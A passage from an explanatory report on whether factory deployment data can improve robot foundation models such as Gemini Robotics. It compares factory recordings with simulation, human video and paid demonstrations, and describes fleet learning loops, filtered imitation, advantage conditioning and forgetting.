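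The result requires that the network can represent the expert's behaviour, that the same policy applies at every step, and that the expert always does the same thing in the same situation. Human operators don't meet the last condition, since two people will plug in a cable differently and the same person will vary between attempts. When the expert varies, Foster and colleagues found that the T² growth can return, unless mistakes are recoverable in roughly the sense described above.

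Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) reached a more pessimistic result for robots in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, which studies actions that can take any value in a range, as joint angles do. They proved that when the expert and the learned policy are both smooth and deterministic, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, even in a system where small disturbances die out on their own. This can happen because demonstrations alone may not show how the system will react to a slightly wrong action, so a correction that would steady one system can destabilize another that looks the same in the data.

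Modern robot models avoid some of this compounding of errors. In simulations by Simchowitz and colleagues, errors grew less with a diffusion policy, which produces an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. Errors shrank further when the policy committed to four or eight actions at a time. The first Gemini Robotics model also outputs actions in batches, known as chunks, so DeepMind already uses one of these remedies. Plain imitation also works with limited compounding if the demonstrations are spread widely enough over the possible situations, which is a reason to collect more varied recordings, whether from factories or laboratories.

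### Rare faults

Factory data is most useful for capturing events too rare to turn up in a laboratory. If a fault occurs once in 10,000 cycles, such as a housing with a sliver of leftover plastic across the hole, the chance of seeing it at least once in n independent cycles is 1 − (1 − 0.0001)ⁿ.

| Recordings | Cycles | Expected number of faults | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory trials | 500 | 0.05 | 4.9% |
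| One station for a day | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| One station for 30 days | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
| 100 stations for a day | 100,000 | 10 | 99.995% |

A laboratory would need about 30,000 trials for a 95% chance of observing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 cycles, while the same fault would occur about ten times a day across 100 factory stations running 1,000 cycles each. The difference grows when there are many kinds of fault. If a job has 50 kinds, each occurring once in 10,000 cycles, something goes wrong every 200 cycles on average. Two or three of the 50 kinds would occur in 500 laboratory trials, while all of them would occur at the 100 stations in a typical day.

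The calculation assumes that faults are independent, but in real factories they cluster. A worn mould might produce 60 bad housings in an afternoon and then none for a week after someone repairs it. The long-run average is still ten a day, but those 60 recordings would all show nearly the same fault. Someone also has to find the faults, and ten among 100,000 recordings are easy to miss unless a failed test or a call for help marks them.

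A laboratory can also stage any fault that its staff know about. Once a factory reports the sliver of plastic, an engineer can glue slivers across 50 housings and record 50 recoveries in an afternoon, which is much faster than waiting for the fault to recur in production. The factory's main contribution is then discovering the fault, and a handful of recordings may be enough for that.

Scale matters here too. With a single pilot station, this particular fault would appear about once every ten days.

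### Variation in parts, light and wear

In DeepMind's laboratory tests of version 1.5, researchers chose each change to the lighting, background, textures and table clutter, and to the objects' shapes and starting positions. In a factory, sunlight moves across the cell during a shift, a new batch arrives with a film of oil on it, the gripper's pads wear smooth, and the housings become a few hundredths of a millimetre tighter as their mould ages. These changes can happen slowly and several at once, and nobody would think to test most of the combinations.

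The team ran competing models in turn on one robot, which cancels some of this variation. That is the right way to compare models, but a factory robot has to keep working while conditions drift. Recordings made over several months would show the drift, though they are more useful if somebody also logs when the pads were new and which batch was running. Without those logs, the data might show that the robot slips more often in March than in January, but not why.

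The Mercedes-Benz trial suggests that the performance gap between the laboratory and the production line can be small. 宋 (2026), in *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*, reported that an Apollo 2 running Gemini Robotics 2.5 picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and placed them in containers in the order the line required, succeeding 96% of the time. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of additional training and dropped very little when the robot moved to the real production line.

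If that is typical, a well-prepared laboratory can supply most of what a robot needs, but there are reasons to doubt that it is. Cardenas sells the robot and gave no figure for the drop, and 宋 noted that the companies did not disclose the length of the trial, the number of attempts or the pace of the line. A short trial would also miss the slow kinds of variation. Placing a bracket in a container tolerates an error of a centimetre, whereas a connector that is a millimetre off may not go in at all.

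### Contact forces

Pushing one part into another produces forces that a camera can't see. Laboratories can record these forces as well as factories can, so force data is a smaller difference between the two than it first appears. *Cortex 2.0* (2026), a report on a robot model for industrial use, describes a mix of real production data and in-house recordings. Its developers record gripper forces during their own teleoperation. For contact-heavy jobs such as sorting screws, they find human demonstrations with a sensor-equipped handheld gripper particularly valuable. They evidently still needed in-house recordings even with access to production data.

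Contact forces depend on whether a person or a policy is controlling the robot. A careful operator who feels resistance will ease off, so the demonstrations contain mostly gentle contact. A policy that presses harder produces force readings that are absent from the demonstrations. *Never Too Late for Force* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a separate distribution shift and tests a remedy that adds recent force readings to an existing VLA and trains it with a version of DAgger in which people correct the robot's own attempts.

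The tasks were folding a towel, inserting a book and placing rings on a Tower of Hanoi. The model with force readings learned faster and performed better than a vision-only model given the same kind of correction. When Wang and colleagues removed either the force readings or the corrections, the robot became less reliable. So the training data has to include force readings recorded during the robot's own attempts.

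None of these tasks required a factory, but a factory would add real parts, with clips that vary in stiffness and holes that vary in width. Agile Robots' torque-sensing arms could record this variation, though DeepMind's models may not be able to use it.

### Did the next step accept the part?

Laboratory researchers decide what counts as success, and DeepMind gives partial credit when a power plug goes only partly into its socket. On a production line, a partly inserted plug may be worse than one on the floor, because it can pass a quick look and then come loose in the customer's car.

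Factory data can include results from checks that the manufacturer runs for its own purposes. An electrical test shows whether current flows, and the next assembly step shows whether the cover fits. These checks weren't designed to favor a robot model, and they can catch errors that no camera would show. They add almost no cost to data collection because the factory already pays for them.

The results are cruder than they seem, however, because each attempt gets only one pass or fail. In the earlier example of an eight-second insertion, that single result covers 80 recorded actions. A failure may be due to a bad housing or a problem at the previous station, and a clumsy insertion may still pass. If the test is at the end of the line, the result may also arrive hours later. The factory test is a more reliable measure of whether the part is good, but a researcher watching the robot can better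 explain why an attempt failed, for example by seeing at once that the grip was wrong.

### Can a million similar cycles teach much?

The obvious objection is that factory data is repetitive, as already noted for programmed cells. A VLA's recordings vary more than those from programmed cells, but only as much as the parts and surroundings do, so a million insertions of one connector still produce very similar eight-second recordings.

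A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of the loss. If n recordings come in groups of m, and recordings within a group have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.01, a million cycles from one station are worth about 100 independent cycles. A million from 100 stations, with 10,000 cycles each, are worth about 9,900. The formula is for estimating averages, not training neural networks, and 0.01 is a guess, so the exact numbers mean little. But it shows how quickly repetition at one station stops adding much information, and why it helps to spread the same recording time over many stations.

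DeepMind's experiments suggest the same thing but don't prove it. In the transfer tests described earlier, pooling data helped ALOHA, which had a large dataset, less than it helped Apollo. That looks like diminishing returns, although the robots also differed in other ways. In the first technical report, the team retrained π0, an existing VLA with published weights, on DeepMind's own varied data, and the retrained model outperformed the public version. The two versions had the same design, so the data probably made the difference. But that data may have helped because it was more varied or because it came from the kind of robot used in the test.

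A clean experiment would vary the number of settings while holding the number of recordings fixed, then do the reverse. Neither of these comparisons did that, so they don't show how many repeated cycles one new setting is worth.

The sceptics are right that more recordings of ordinary cycles add little once a policy handles the normal case. If DeepMind's deduplication covers robot recordings, much of a factory's data might never be used to train the model. The sceptics are also right about the base model. It has to cope with new tasks and new places, so another thousand laboratory tasks would probably help it more than another million insertions of one connector.

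Volume matters most when the aim is to make one job work nearly every time. If 100 stations each run 1,000 cycles a day and succeed 98% of the time, they produce 98,000 successes, most of them redundant, and 2,000 failures. Those failures are the data needed to fine-tune a copy of the model for that job, and the only way to collect them is to run all the cycles. Measuring a very low failure rate also requires a large number of cycles.

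The choice of sites matters as much as the number of robots. Agile Robots' own factory would be the easiest place to start, because the company controls the line and can install any cameras it wants. But 100 robots there would share one building, one set of suppliers and one maintenance crew. Ten robots at each of ten customers would probably teach the base model more, though this would be much harder to arrange.

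## Could simulation, human video or paid demonstrations supply the same thing?

Simulation, human video and paid demonstrations could probably supply most of what a base model has to learn. One of the best results of 2026 came from a model that learned from half a million hours of people's manual work and then needed about an hour of robot data for each new task. These sources are less useful for the last few millimetres of a job that depends on contact, and they can't show how a factory's current model fails on that factory's parts.

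### Practice in simulation

A simulator replaces the real cell with a computer model. Engineers specify the shape, mass and friction of each object, and a program called a physics engine calculates how the objects move and collide when the virtual robot acts. The policy attempts the task thousands of times while the simulator saves the rendered images, joint positions and actions. Because the simulator tracks the position of every object, it can also mark each attempt as a success or a failure. Engineers then train the policy to repeat the actions that succeeded.

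Building the simulated scene takes a lot of skilled work. DeepMind says that Gemini 4 Argon, Google's general-purpose AI model, did some of this work for Gemini Robotics 2.5, building virtual practice spaces from a single camera view and reviewing replays of the robot's mistakes. *Gemini 4 Argon for Robotics* (Rao, 2026) describes a test in which Argon controlled Spot, a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot with an arm, which had to put cans in a bin opened by a foot pedal. Argon first built a working model of the bin in MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, and practised balancing on three legs there. Spot then stepped on the real pedal and dropped the can in. According to Rao, Argon can also build simulations from first-person video or a sketch on paper.

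There are fewer measurements than demonstrations. Rao reports that Argon scored 87% on ERQA, a test of reasoning about physical scenes, ahead of every other leading model. But a model could do well on that test and still build a virtual bin whose pedal is too stiff. For version 2.5, *Google DeepMind presenta Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Abel, 2026) gives success rates 30% to 100% above those of earlier versions. If those are relative gains, as the wording suggests, a robot that used to succeed 40% of the time would now succeed 52% to 80% of the time. The figure covers everything that changed between versions, so it doesn't isolate Argon's contribution. To measure that, DeepMind would have to train the model with and without the practice spaces and run both versions on the same robot, as it did for motion transfer.

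The replays are different because a robot has to make a mistake before Argon can review it. Argon's reviews make recordings of failures easier to use, which strengthens the case for collecting them in factories.

### Why contact is hard to simulate

An arm moving through empty air is easy to simulate because its motion depends mostly on masses and motor forces that engineers know well. Contact is much harder to simulate. Suppose a gripper holds a half-kilogram part between two flat fingers. The part weighs 4.9 newtons and slips unless 2μN ≥ 4.9, where N is the squeezing force in newtons and μ is the coefficient of friction between finger and part. If μ is 0.3, a squeeze of 8.2 newtons is enough. If a film of oil lowers μ to 0.1, the gripper needs 24.5 newtons. A policy that learned in simulation to squeeze with 10 newtons would drop every oily part, and a single camera view gives little information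 about μ.

Physics engines also introduce errors by moving the scene forward in steps of roughly a millisecond. A connector travelling at 100 millimetres a second covers 0.1 millimetres in that time, which can be more than the gap around it, so it may be free in one step and overlap the housing in the next. Engines commonly allow a slight overlap and push the surfaces apart with a spring-like force. This is accurate enough for a can falling into a bin, but it distorts the forces a robot would use to detect that a plug is jamming.

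Flexible materials are even harder to simulate. Six numbers describe the position and orientation of a rigid part, but a cable can bend anywhere along its length, so the simulator has to divide it into many short pieces, each with an assumed stiffness. A real cable also keeps some of its curl from the reel.

Adjusting the simulator to match real recordings helps, but only up to a point. In *What 30,000 Hours of Ego-centric Video Does Not Teach*, Dong, Bagchi and colleagues (2026) note that contact, friction and deformation remain hard to simulate accurately even then. *Advancing Real2Sim2Real Transfer for Policy Training via Embodied World Modeling* describes a system that fits friction and motor settings to real observations and turns the simulator's crude images into realistic video. The system estimated the physical settings much faster than an older search method, but with only 3.74%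 less error. Training policies in the resulting environment improved average task success by 29.17%. So a simulator can be useful without fully accurate physics, at least for tasks that tolerate some error.

A newer approach replaces hand-written physics with a world model, a neural network that learns from video to predict what a camera will see after a given action. Google's is called Gemini Omni, and Rao shows Argon controlling a pair of virtual hands in it to arrange letter tiles.

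Dong and colleagues tested how well world models learn contact. They trained versions of Nvidia's Cosmos 3 on 300 to 30,000 hours of video of people handling objects. Each model received the first frame of an unfamiliar clip and the person's movements, and had to predict the rest of the clip. The team scored how closely the predicted outlines of hands and objects overlapped the real ones. A perfect prediction would score only about 0.93 for hands and 0.90 for objects, because the tracking software makes errors.

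With 100 times more data, the score for objects rose by 0.14 in one model and 0.10 in a smaller one. Scores for hands came close to their limit, while scores for objects stayed far below theirs. In one clip, the best model put the hands almost exactly in the right place, but the sheet of paper they were folding had the wrong shape throughout. A training method that concentrated on the moving objects narrowed the gap but did not close it. For now, a world model is poorly suited to practising how to seat a connector, because the important part of that job is what happens to the object.

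### From a person's hand to a robot's

The same kind of video, called egocentric video, can also train a policy directly. It usually comes from a camera worn on the head of someone doing ordinary work. Recording it requires no robot, and thousands of people can record at once. But the video doesn't contain actions in a form that a robot can use, so software has to estimate them.

1. The software finds the hands in each frame and estimates the position in space of the wrist and about 20 finger joints.
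2. It works out how the camera moved and subtracts that, so that a turn of the head doesn't look like a movement of the hand.
3. It treats the change in the wrist's position and angle between frames as the arm's action.
4. It converts the fingers' pose into a target for the robot's hand. For a simple gripper, the distance between thumb and forefinger may do. For a hand with many joints, the software can search for the joint angles q that minimize Σᵢ ‖fᵢ(q) − pᵢ‖², where pᵢ is the position of the person's i-th fingertip relative to the wrist and fᵢ(q) is where the robot's fingertip would be.

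*EgoStudy* (2026) uses wrist motion and fingertip poses as a shared format for human and robot recordings, instead of converting everything into one robot's joint angles. This lets a model learn from both.

The study closest to DeepMind's situation is *EgoScale* (2026), from Nvidia and two American universities, because it trained a VLA for a dexterous hand. The VLA learned first from 20,854 hours of labelled egocentric video and then from a small set of matched human and robot recordings. With a robot hand that can move in 22 independent ways, its average success rate was 54% better than without the pretraining. The team also found a log-linear scaling law, which has the form

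L = a − b log D

where D is the hours of video, a and b are constants, and L is the validation loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the actions in recordings kept out of training. Each tenfold increase in data lowers the loss by the same amount, so going from 20,000 hours to 200,000 helps only as much as going from 2,000 to 20,000 did.

Researchers disagree about how useful an hour of human video is compared with an hour of robot data. *HumanScale* (2026) compared egocentric and real-robot pretraining at 100, 1,000 and 5,000 hours. It found that human video can outperform robot data hour for hour, and attributed this to the variety of the footage. In *HumanNet* (2026), 1,000 hours of human video roughly matched 100 hours of robot data. The two studies used different models and robot data, and both measured performance by validation loss. *UniWAM* (2026) found that adding human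 video to a small robot dataset made the robot perform worse on unfamiliar tasks, and that the video began to help only once the data reached about 1,000 hours.

A lower loss doesn't guarantee a better robot, because it doesn't show whether errors will compound once the robot acts on its own. In UniWAM's tests, loss and real-world success improved together. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) measured robots' success in action and found that both the variety and the length of the human video matter.

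In the largest experiment so far, Dyna Robotics trained DYNA-2 on up to a million hours of human video. The model predicts future video as well as actions, and Dyna adapts it to a new robot with a few hours of local data. topicqueue's *A Million Hours of Human Video, Zero Robot Frames* reports that its aggregate score on 14 tasks after that adaptation rose from 20% with 1,000 hours of human video to 28% with 10,000, 45% with 100,000 and 53% with a million. The robot never managed to turn a key in a lockbox with up to 100,000 hours, but succeeded 90% of the time with a million. That is good evidence that human video can teach precise contact, although it is one task out of 14, and an overall score of 53% is far too low for a factory.

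A robot can sometimes learn a task from a single video. Antipov (2026), in *Робот посмотрел одно видео и научился новому трюку*, reported that Argon taught an Apollo humanoid to play cornhole, a beanbag-throwing game, this way. The developers say the robot made seven successful throws.

Ordinary video doesn't record contact forces and, like other demonstrations, rarely shows how to recover from a robot's typical errors. But it can be recorded in factories as well as in homes and workshops. If workers who already do the job agree to wear cameras, a manufacturer could record the real parts, oil and lighting before the first robot arrives.

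### Paid demonstrations

Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* (November 2025) reported a dataset of 270,000 hours of real handling work from thousands of homes, warehouses and workplaces, growing by more than 10,000 hours a week. Generalist AI, a robotics company, collects data with outside partners it calls data foundries, which serve a similar purpose to Agile Robots' data farms.

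*From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* reports that much of the recording relies on "data hands", wearable pincers that capture pictures and small movements while people work. A pincer opens and closes much like a robot's gripper, so converting its movements into a robot's takes less guesswork than converting those of a bare hand. The wearer also works at a natural speed, while teleoperators tend to be slower because they deal with delays and poor views and can't feel what the robot touches.

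Generalist AI found that more pretraining data improved results after fine-tuning on all 16 sets of tasks it tried. It describes the trend with a power law,

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

where L is the error in predicting the next action, D is the number of recorded movements in the pretraining data, and D_c and α are constants that depend on the task. The exponent decides how expensive progress is. If α were 0.1, a value chosen only for illustration, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

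The company also tested GEN-0 on real robots in blind comparisons. More pretraining raised the success rate when the model had only 5.6 hours of data for the task. The best results, up to 99%, came from combining the full pretraining dataset with more than 550 hours of task data. This suggested that bought data helps a model when recordings of the job are scarce, but that high reliability still takes many hours of them.

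Five months later, the successor, Generalist AI's *GEN-1*, weakened that conclusion. It describes a model pretrained on over half a million hours of human recordings and no robot data, then trained on about one hour of robot data per task.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuums | 2% | 50% | 99% |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% |

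The model also packed blocks more than 1,800 times in a row and sorted car parts into kits for over an hour without help. This is the strongest evidence against the need for a factory data loop, though one hour is less than a single shift. But more data was only one of the changes from GEN-0. Generalist AI also credits better training methods, including reinforcement learning, in which the robot improves through its own attempts. Demonstrations alone therefore didn't produce the 99% rate. The company adds that some tasks it tried fall short of that rate and that some jobs would need a higher one.

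Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* describes a model that can learn simple, short tasks from one example with no additional training. IoT Tech News reported an average success rate of 59% across ten tasks. Learning from one example could help an engineer set up a new job quickly, but a robot that fails about two times in five isn't ready to do the job.

### How much could 100 factory robots record?

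A fleet of 100 factory robots could record about as many hours in a year as GEN-0's whole dataset. Suppose each robot runs 16 hours a day for 250 days a year and handles parts for three-quarters of that time. Then the fleet records

100 × 16 × 250 × 0.75 = 300,000 hours.

On a single shift it would be half that. Generalist AI's 10,000 hours a week comes to 520,000 hours a year, which about 173 such robots would match. A successful flywheel could therefore compete on volume, but Agile Robots would first have to get 100 Gemini-controlled robots into steady production.

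The factory data would be far less varied than the paid demonstrations. If the 100 robots were split across ten jobs, each job would get 30,000 hours. Generalist AI says its dataset covers millions of activities, which works out at no more than about 16 minutes each on average. The company compared different mixtures of data and found that quality and diversity mattered more than volume, so the paid demonstrations are almost certainly more useful for training a base model.

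The comparison changes if only the failures count. If the robots succeed 98% of the time and failed attempts take as long as successful ones, 300,000 hours would include 6,000 hours of failures. A data foundry can't sell those hours because its workers aren't running the policy.

### The mistakes of the current model

None of these substitutes can supply the current policy's failures under real production conditions, and recordings of those failures go out of date when engineers retrain the policy. For example, if one version drops oily brackets, engineers might retrain it to grip harder, and the new version might then crack thin plastic clips. Neither the old recordings nor half a million hours of skilled human work would show the cracked clips. Somebody has to run the new version to find such failures, and a laboratory would probably miss the rarer ones.

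It is also hard to buy a judgment of whether each attempt succeeded. In a simulator, success means meeting a condition an engineer wrote, such as a connector being within 0.2 millimetres of its seat. A paid demonstrator stops when the job looks done. Generalist AI points out that the definition of success depends on the task, the workflow and the user. A factory's own tests and its next assembly step already apply the user's definition.

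## How does the record of a working robot become a better model?

Engineers label the record, choose which parts to train on, train a new version of the model and check that it performs better than the old one. Agile Robots and DeepMind have not published their procedure, but other groups have described similar loops in detail since late 2025. One of these runs on a Gemini Robotics model.

Some of the tools already exist in Google DeepMind's *Safari SDK*, a software kit for using the Gemini Robotics models. It includes a command-line program called "flywheel" for uploading recordings, training a model on them, and running or downloading the result. To start a training run, a tester supplies a task ID, a start date and an end date. These settings select recordings by task and date but don't separate good attempts from bad ones. That sorting is much of the difficulty of a data loop, and the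 tester presumably has to do it before uploading.

### One turn of the loop

At a station where robots push connectors into housings, one turn of the loop might go as follows.

1. Deploy. Engineers install one version of the policy on every robot that does the job.
2. Record. Each robot saves a training record of every attempt, along with the policy's version number.
3. Detect failures. The station's electrical test, or a person, marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.
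4. Label. A person or a second model works out which moments of each attempt were good or bad. Rao lists this kind of after-the-fact labelling among the uses of Gemini 4 Argon.
5. Select. Engineers drop corrupted files and near-duplicates, then decide how often the training should draw on each remaining recording.
6. Train. A new policy learns from the selection, often mixed with the original demonstrations.
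7. Test. The old and new versions do the same job under the same conditions, ideally on robots that supplied none of the training data.
8. Release. If the new version wins, engineers install it, keep the old one as a fallback and return to step 1.

*Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) describes a loop with up to 96 two-armed AgiBot G2 robots, which in the largest experiment packed phones and accessories into boxes. In one day, the fleet made 9,834 attempts. People marked each one as a success or a failure, reset the table and watched for danger. Faults interrupted some part of the fleet every 22 minutes on average, but the other robots carried on, so faults took up only 1.3% of the robots' time. Each attempt took two to three minutes and filled about 1.6 gigabytes.

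A production line would reduce the work of scoring each attempt and setting up the next one, because the factory's tests already check the result and the line delivers the next part automatically.

Replacing the robots' policy too often can also reduce success. With 16 robots, the phone-packing team got its best result, 86.7% success, when it gave the fleet a new policy every 500 training updates. Success fell to 80.0% with a new policy every 1,500 updates and to 75.0% with one every 100, perhaps because each version then produced too little experience. A factory would have to replace policies much less often, since somebody has to check each version before it handles real products.

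### Copying only the good attempts

The simplest way to learn from the record is filtered imitation, in which engineers keep only the successful attempts and train on them with the plain imitation rule given earlier. A robot can improve by copying itself because its behaviour varies between attempts, and copying only the successes makes the successful variants more likely.

A short calculation shows why. Let p(τ) be the probability that the current policy produces a particular attempt τ, and let J be the policy's success rate, which is the sum of p(τ) over all successful attempts. If ∇ denotes the effect of a small change in the network's weights (its internal numbers), then ∇p(τ) = p(τ) ∇log p(τ), and therefore

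∇J = Σ p(τ) ∇log p(τ) = J × (average of ∇log p(τ) over the successes).

The weights affect p(τ) only through the robot's choice of actions, so ∇log p(τ) is the sum of ∇log π(a | o, l) over the attempt. Imitation training increases those log-probabilities, so a small training step on the successes also raises J. *Learning from Fleet Experience* proves a version of this result, assuming the recordings come from the current policy.

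Training only on successful attempts underrepresents hard cases. Suppose 900 of 1,000 housings arrive straight and the robot succeeds on 99% of them, while 100 arrive tilted and it succeeds on 40%. Keeping only the successes leaves 891 straight housings and 40 tilted ones. Tilted housings, where the robot most needs practice, make up 10% of the work but only 4.3% of the training data.

The phone-packing team dealt with this by using failures as search queries. Its software takes up to three seconds of recording from just before a failure and searches the successful attempts for passages with similar images and joint positions. It picks the ten closest matches, adds a second of recording on either side of each, and trains the model on those passages more often, without ever training it to copy the failed actions.

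With 16 robots, removing the search lowered success at phone packing from 86.7% to 64.2%. The policy had started at 79.2%, so copying successes indiscriminately made it worse. The calculation can still be correct, but it guarantees little in practice because real training takes many large steps and reuses recordings from older versions of the policy.

With the search, average success on five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%. Success on one task, which includes pushing a plug into a power strip, rose from 60.0% to 97.5%. Results were worse with small fleets. With eight robots, success fell on two of the five tasks, possibly because the successful attempts didn't cover enough of the situations in which the policy failed. Success rates could fall in a small factory pilot in the same way.

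### Letting people correct the robot

In the second method, a person watches the robot and takes over when it seems about to fail. Engineers then train the model on the person's actions. Roboticists call this human-gated DAgger, or HG-DAgger, because the person decides when to step in.

Most of the improvement in the fleet experiment came from human corrections, which raised average success from 36.3% to 81.0% before the robots began to learn from their own successes. But adding more robots eventually stopped helping on two of the harder tasks and lowered performance on a third, perhaps because the operators couldn't watch every robot closely. Corrections from a single robot sometimes produced a worse policy than the demonstrations alone. The team suspects that the policy had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits.

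*π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) points out that taking over from the robot is disruptive, that even experts correct inconsistently, and that corrections rarely improve subtler qualities such as speed. People may also be worse at the job than the robot they are correcting. When six operators drove the AgiBot robots remotely, they packed the phone box correctly 75.0% of the time, compared with 98.3% for the final policy. Corrections are therefore most valuable early, while the robot still makes mistakes that a person can easily fix.

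### Labelling actions as better or worse than usual

Advantage conditioning keeps all the recordings, including the failures, and adds a label saying how good each action was. Amin and colleagues, who work at the American robotics company Physical Intelligence, first train a second network to predict how far the robot is from finishing. They call its prediction the value, V(o). Each step costs 1 point, a successful finish costs nothing more and a failure costs a large penalty, so V = −40 means roughly "40 steps to go". The advantage of the actions taken over the next N steps is

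A = (rₜ + … + rₜ₊ₙ₋₁) + V(oₜ₊ₙ) − V(oₜ),

where r is the reward at each step, here −1 (the subscript n stands for N). Suppose the value is −40 and the robot works for 10 steps. If it lines the connector up neatly and the value becomes −25, the advantage is −10 − 25 + 40 = 5. If the connector slips and the value drops to −60, the advantage is −30.

The software compares A with a threshold for the task and adds "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative" to the model's input. Training then works like ordinary imitation, except that the network learns to associate each label with a different quality of action. When the robot is working, the software always supplies the positive label. Amin and colleagues also label every human correction as positive. This method cut failures by about half on some of their hardest tasks.

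It is unclear which method is best, because the published comparisons disagree. *Learning while Deploying* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports scores for robots on four long jobs such as making tea. Demonstrations alone scored 0.68, HG-DAgger 0.73, advantage conditioning 0.77 and the team's own reinforcement learning method 0.91. In the AgiBot G2 experiment, filtered imitation with the failure search beat advantage conditioning by 11.5 percentage points on average. In both cases, the team's own method beat rival methods that the team had adapted itself. The G2 team, for example, gave advantage conditioning only one round of improvement.

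### A specialist for one site or a better model for everyone?

Agile Robots described a single flywheel, but the recordings could help train either a specialist model fine-tuned for one site or the base model that all users share. These are separate feedback loops, and DeepMind and the factory benefit differently from each.

A basic form of the specialist loop is already available. *Gemini Robotics On-Device brings AI to local robotic devices* (Parada, 2025) introduced the first DeepMind VLA that outside developers could fine-tune. After training on fewer than 100 examples per task, the model averaged about 68% success across seven dexterous tasks. A data loop would have to eliminate most of the remaining failures.

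Fine-tuning a specialist model appeals to a factory owner because it is aimed at the owner's own job and could produce results within days or weeks. DeepMind would get a satisfied customer and a demonstration that its model can do industrial work, but its base model would stay the same. The specialist would also become outdated quickly, since Parada announced Gemini Robotics 2.5 less than four months after version 2, and moving a specialist to a new base model means fine-tuning it again. The labelled recordings may therefore stay useful for longer than the specialist trained on them.

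When recordings from many factories train a shared model, DeepMind gains more than any one factory. Recordings of one factory's jammed connectors could help robots elsewhere that have never handled that connector. The factory would gain less from its own recordings because they would be a tiny fraction of the training set, and it would have to wait for the next model release. It would benefit from other factories' recordings in return, but so would its competitors.

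Labeling each recording would help here too. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the π0.7 model receives notes about each recording as an extra input, which lets lower-quality data improve the model instead of degrading it.

### Why retraining can damage old skills

A network uses the same weights for many skills. Training on connectors changes those weights to reduce error on connectors, and nothing in the training rule prevents error on other tasks from rising.

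*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) measured forgetting in simulation. When π0 learned ten object-handling tasks one after another, it averaged 91% success as it learned each one, but its success on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points. Mixing in about a fifth of the old recordings eliminated the loss. With 2% of the old recordings, the average loss was roughly 10 to 20 points for the two models tested. Lost skills also came back after a little retraining, which suggests that the network had kept much of what it needed for them.

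How much a model forgets also depends on the training method. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) found little forgetting when large pretrained VLAs learned tasks in sequence through reinforcement learning, partly because such training tends to keep the new policy close to the old one.

Yadav, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Robot Policies via Parameter Merging*, tested another remedy, which is to average the weights from before and after fine-tuning:

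θ = (1 − α) θ_before + α θ_after.

With α = 0.5, each weight ends up halfway between its old and new values. On a Franka arm, policies made this way had about 40% higher success on average than the best earlier methods when the researchers changed the scene, the objects or the camera view. The comparison also shows that a specialist policy, fine-tuned on a few dozen demonstrations from one setting, can do well there but fail when the background changes.

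Forgetting is a minor problem for a robot that only inserts connectors, but it would be a serious one for a base model with thousands of uses. Mixing in old data requires the original training data, and averaging requires the model's weights. DeepMind has both, but an outside customer who can only submit recordings has neither. Agile Robots may have better access as a research partner, though the companies haven't said so.

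One model can improve at several skills at once. Wang and colleagues trained one shared policy for eight tasks on 16 robots, using old and new recordings together. During the robots' four hours of practice, the team updated only the part of the network that produces actions, not the part that interprets images and language. Average success reached 95%, counting partial credit on the four long tasks. A base model has to handle far more than eight tasks.

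### A published loop on a Gemini model

The closest published example of what the partnership could do is a July 2026 experiment by Chen, Srikanth and colleagues, described in *CLIFT* (Closed-Loop Iterative Fine-Tuning). Two of the researchers work at Google DeepMind, and most of the others are at the University of California, Berkeley. The team used Gemini Robotics On-Device, the compact VLA, on a Unitree G1 humanoid.

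Chen and colleagues worked under the same constraints as an outside customer. They could send training examples to DeepMind's fine-tuning service and receive a policy back, but they couldn't see the weights, change the training rule or look up the probability the model assigned to an action. Standard reinforcement learning needs that kind of access, so they wrote the feedback into the training examples as advantage labels.

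To produce the labels, the researchers built a reward model, a network that scores how well a task is going at each moment.

1. They sampled 100 pairs of recordings from human demonstrations, including failed ones, and from attempts by the first policy. One expert watched each pair side by side and chose the better attempt, taking into account clean grasps, smooth movement and safe contact as well as success.
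2. They asked GPT-5.5, a general AI model from OpenAI, to score frames from each recording between 0 and 100. A visible failure, such as a dropped object, had to score 0. The model did this 12 times for each recording, with some randomness.
3. For each recording, they kept one of the 12 sets of scores, choosing so that the totals agreed with as many of the expert's 100 choices as possible.
4. They trained a smaller vision-language model to reproduce the chosen scores and used it, without further changes, for all three tasks.

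The 100 comparisons take little work, but they constrain the reward model only loosely. They cover about 200 recordings, so most recordings appear in only one comparison. A pair of such recordings has 12 × 12 = 144 combinations of scores, and only one combination needs to agree with the expert. Much of the reward model's judgement must therefore come from GPT-5.5 and the written scoring instructions.

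### One action chunk, from recording to label

The humanoid's policy outputs actions in chunks that cover 1.6 seconds. Suppose the robot is trying to put a bottle into a cup carrier and has just brought the bottle over the opening. To judge the next chunk, the software adds up the reward model's scores over the following 1.8 seconds:

G = Σ γᵏ R(oₜ₊ₖ, l), for k = 0 to H.

Here R is the score for the robot's situation k steps after the chunk begins at time t, H is the number of steps in 1.8 seconds, and γ is a discount factor that makes later scores count slightly less. For example, if γ = 0.9 and the scores at five evenly spaced moments are 60, 62, 66, 72 and 80 as the bottle slides in, then G = 60 + 55.8 + 53.5 + 52.5 + 52.5 ≈ 274. These numbers and the ones below are invented.

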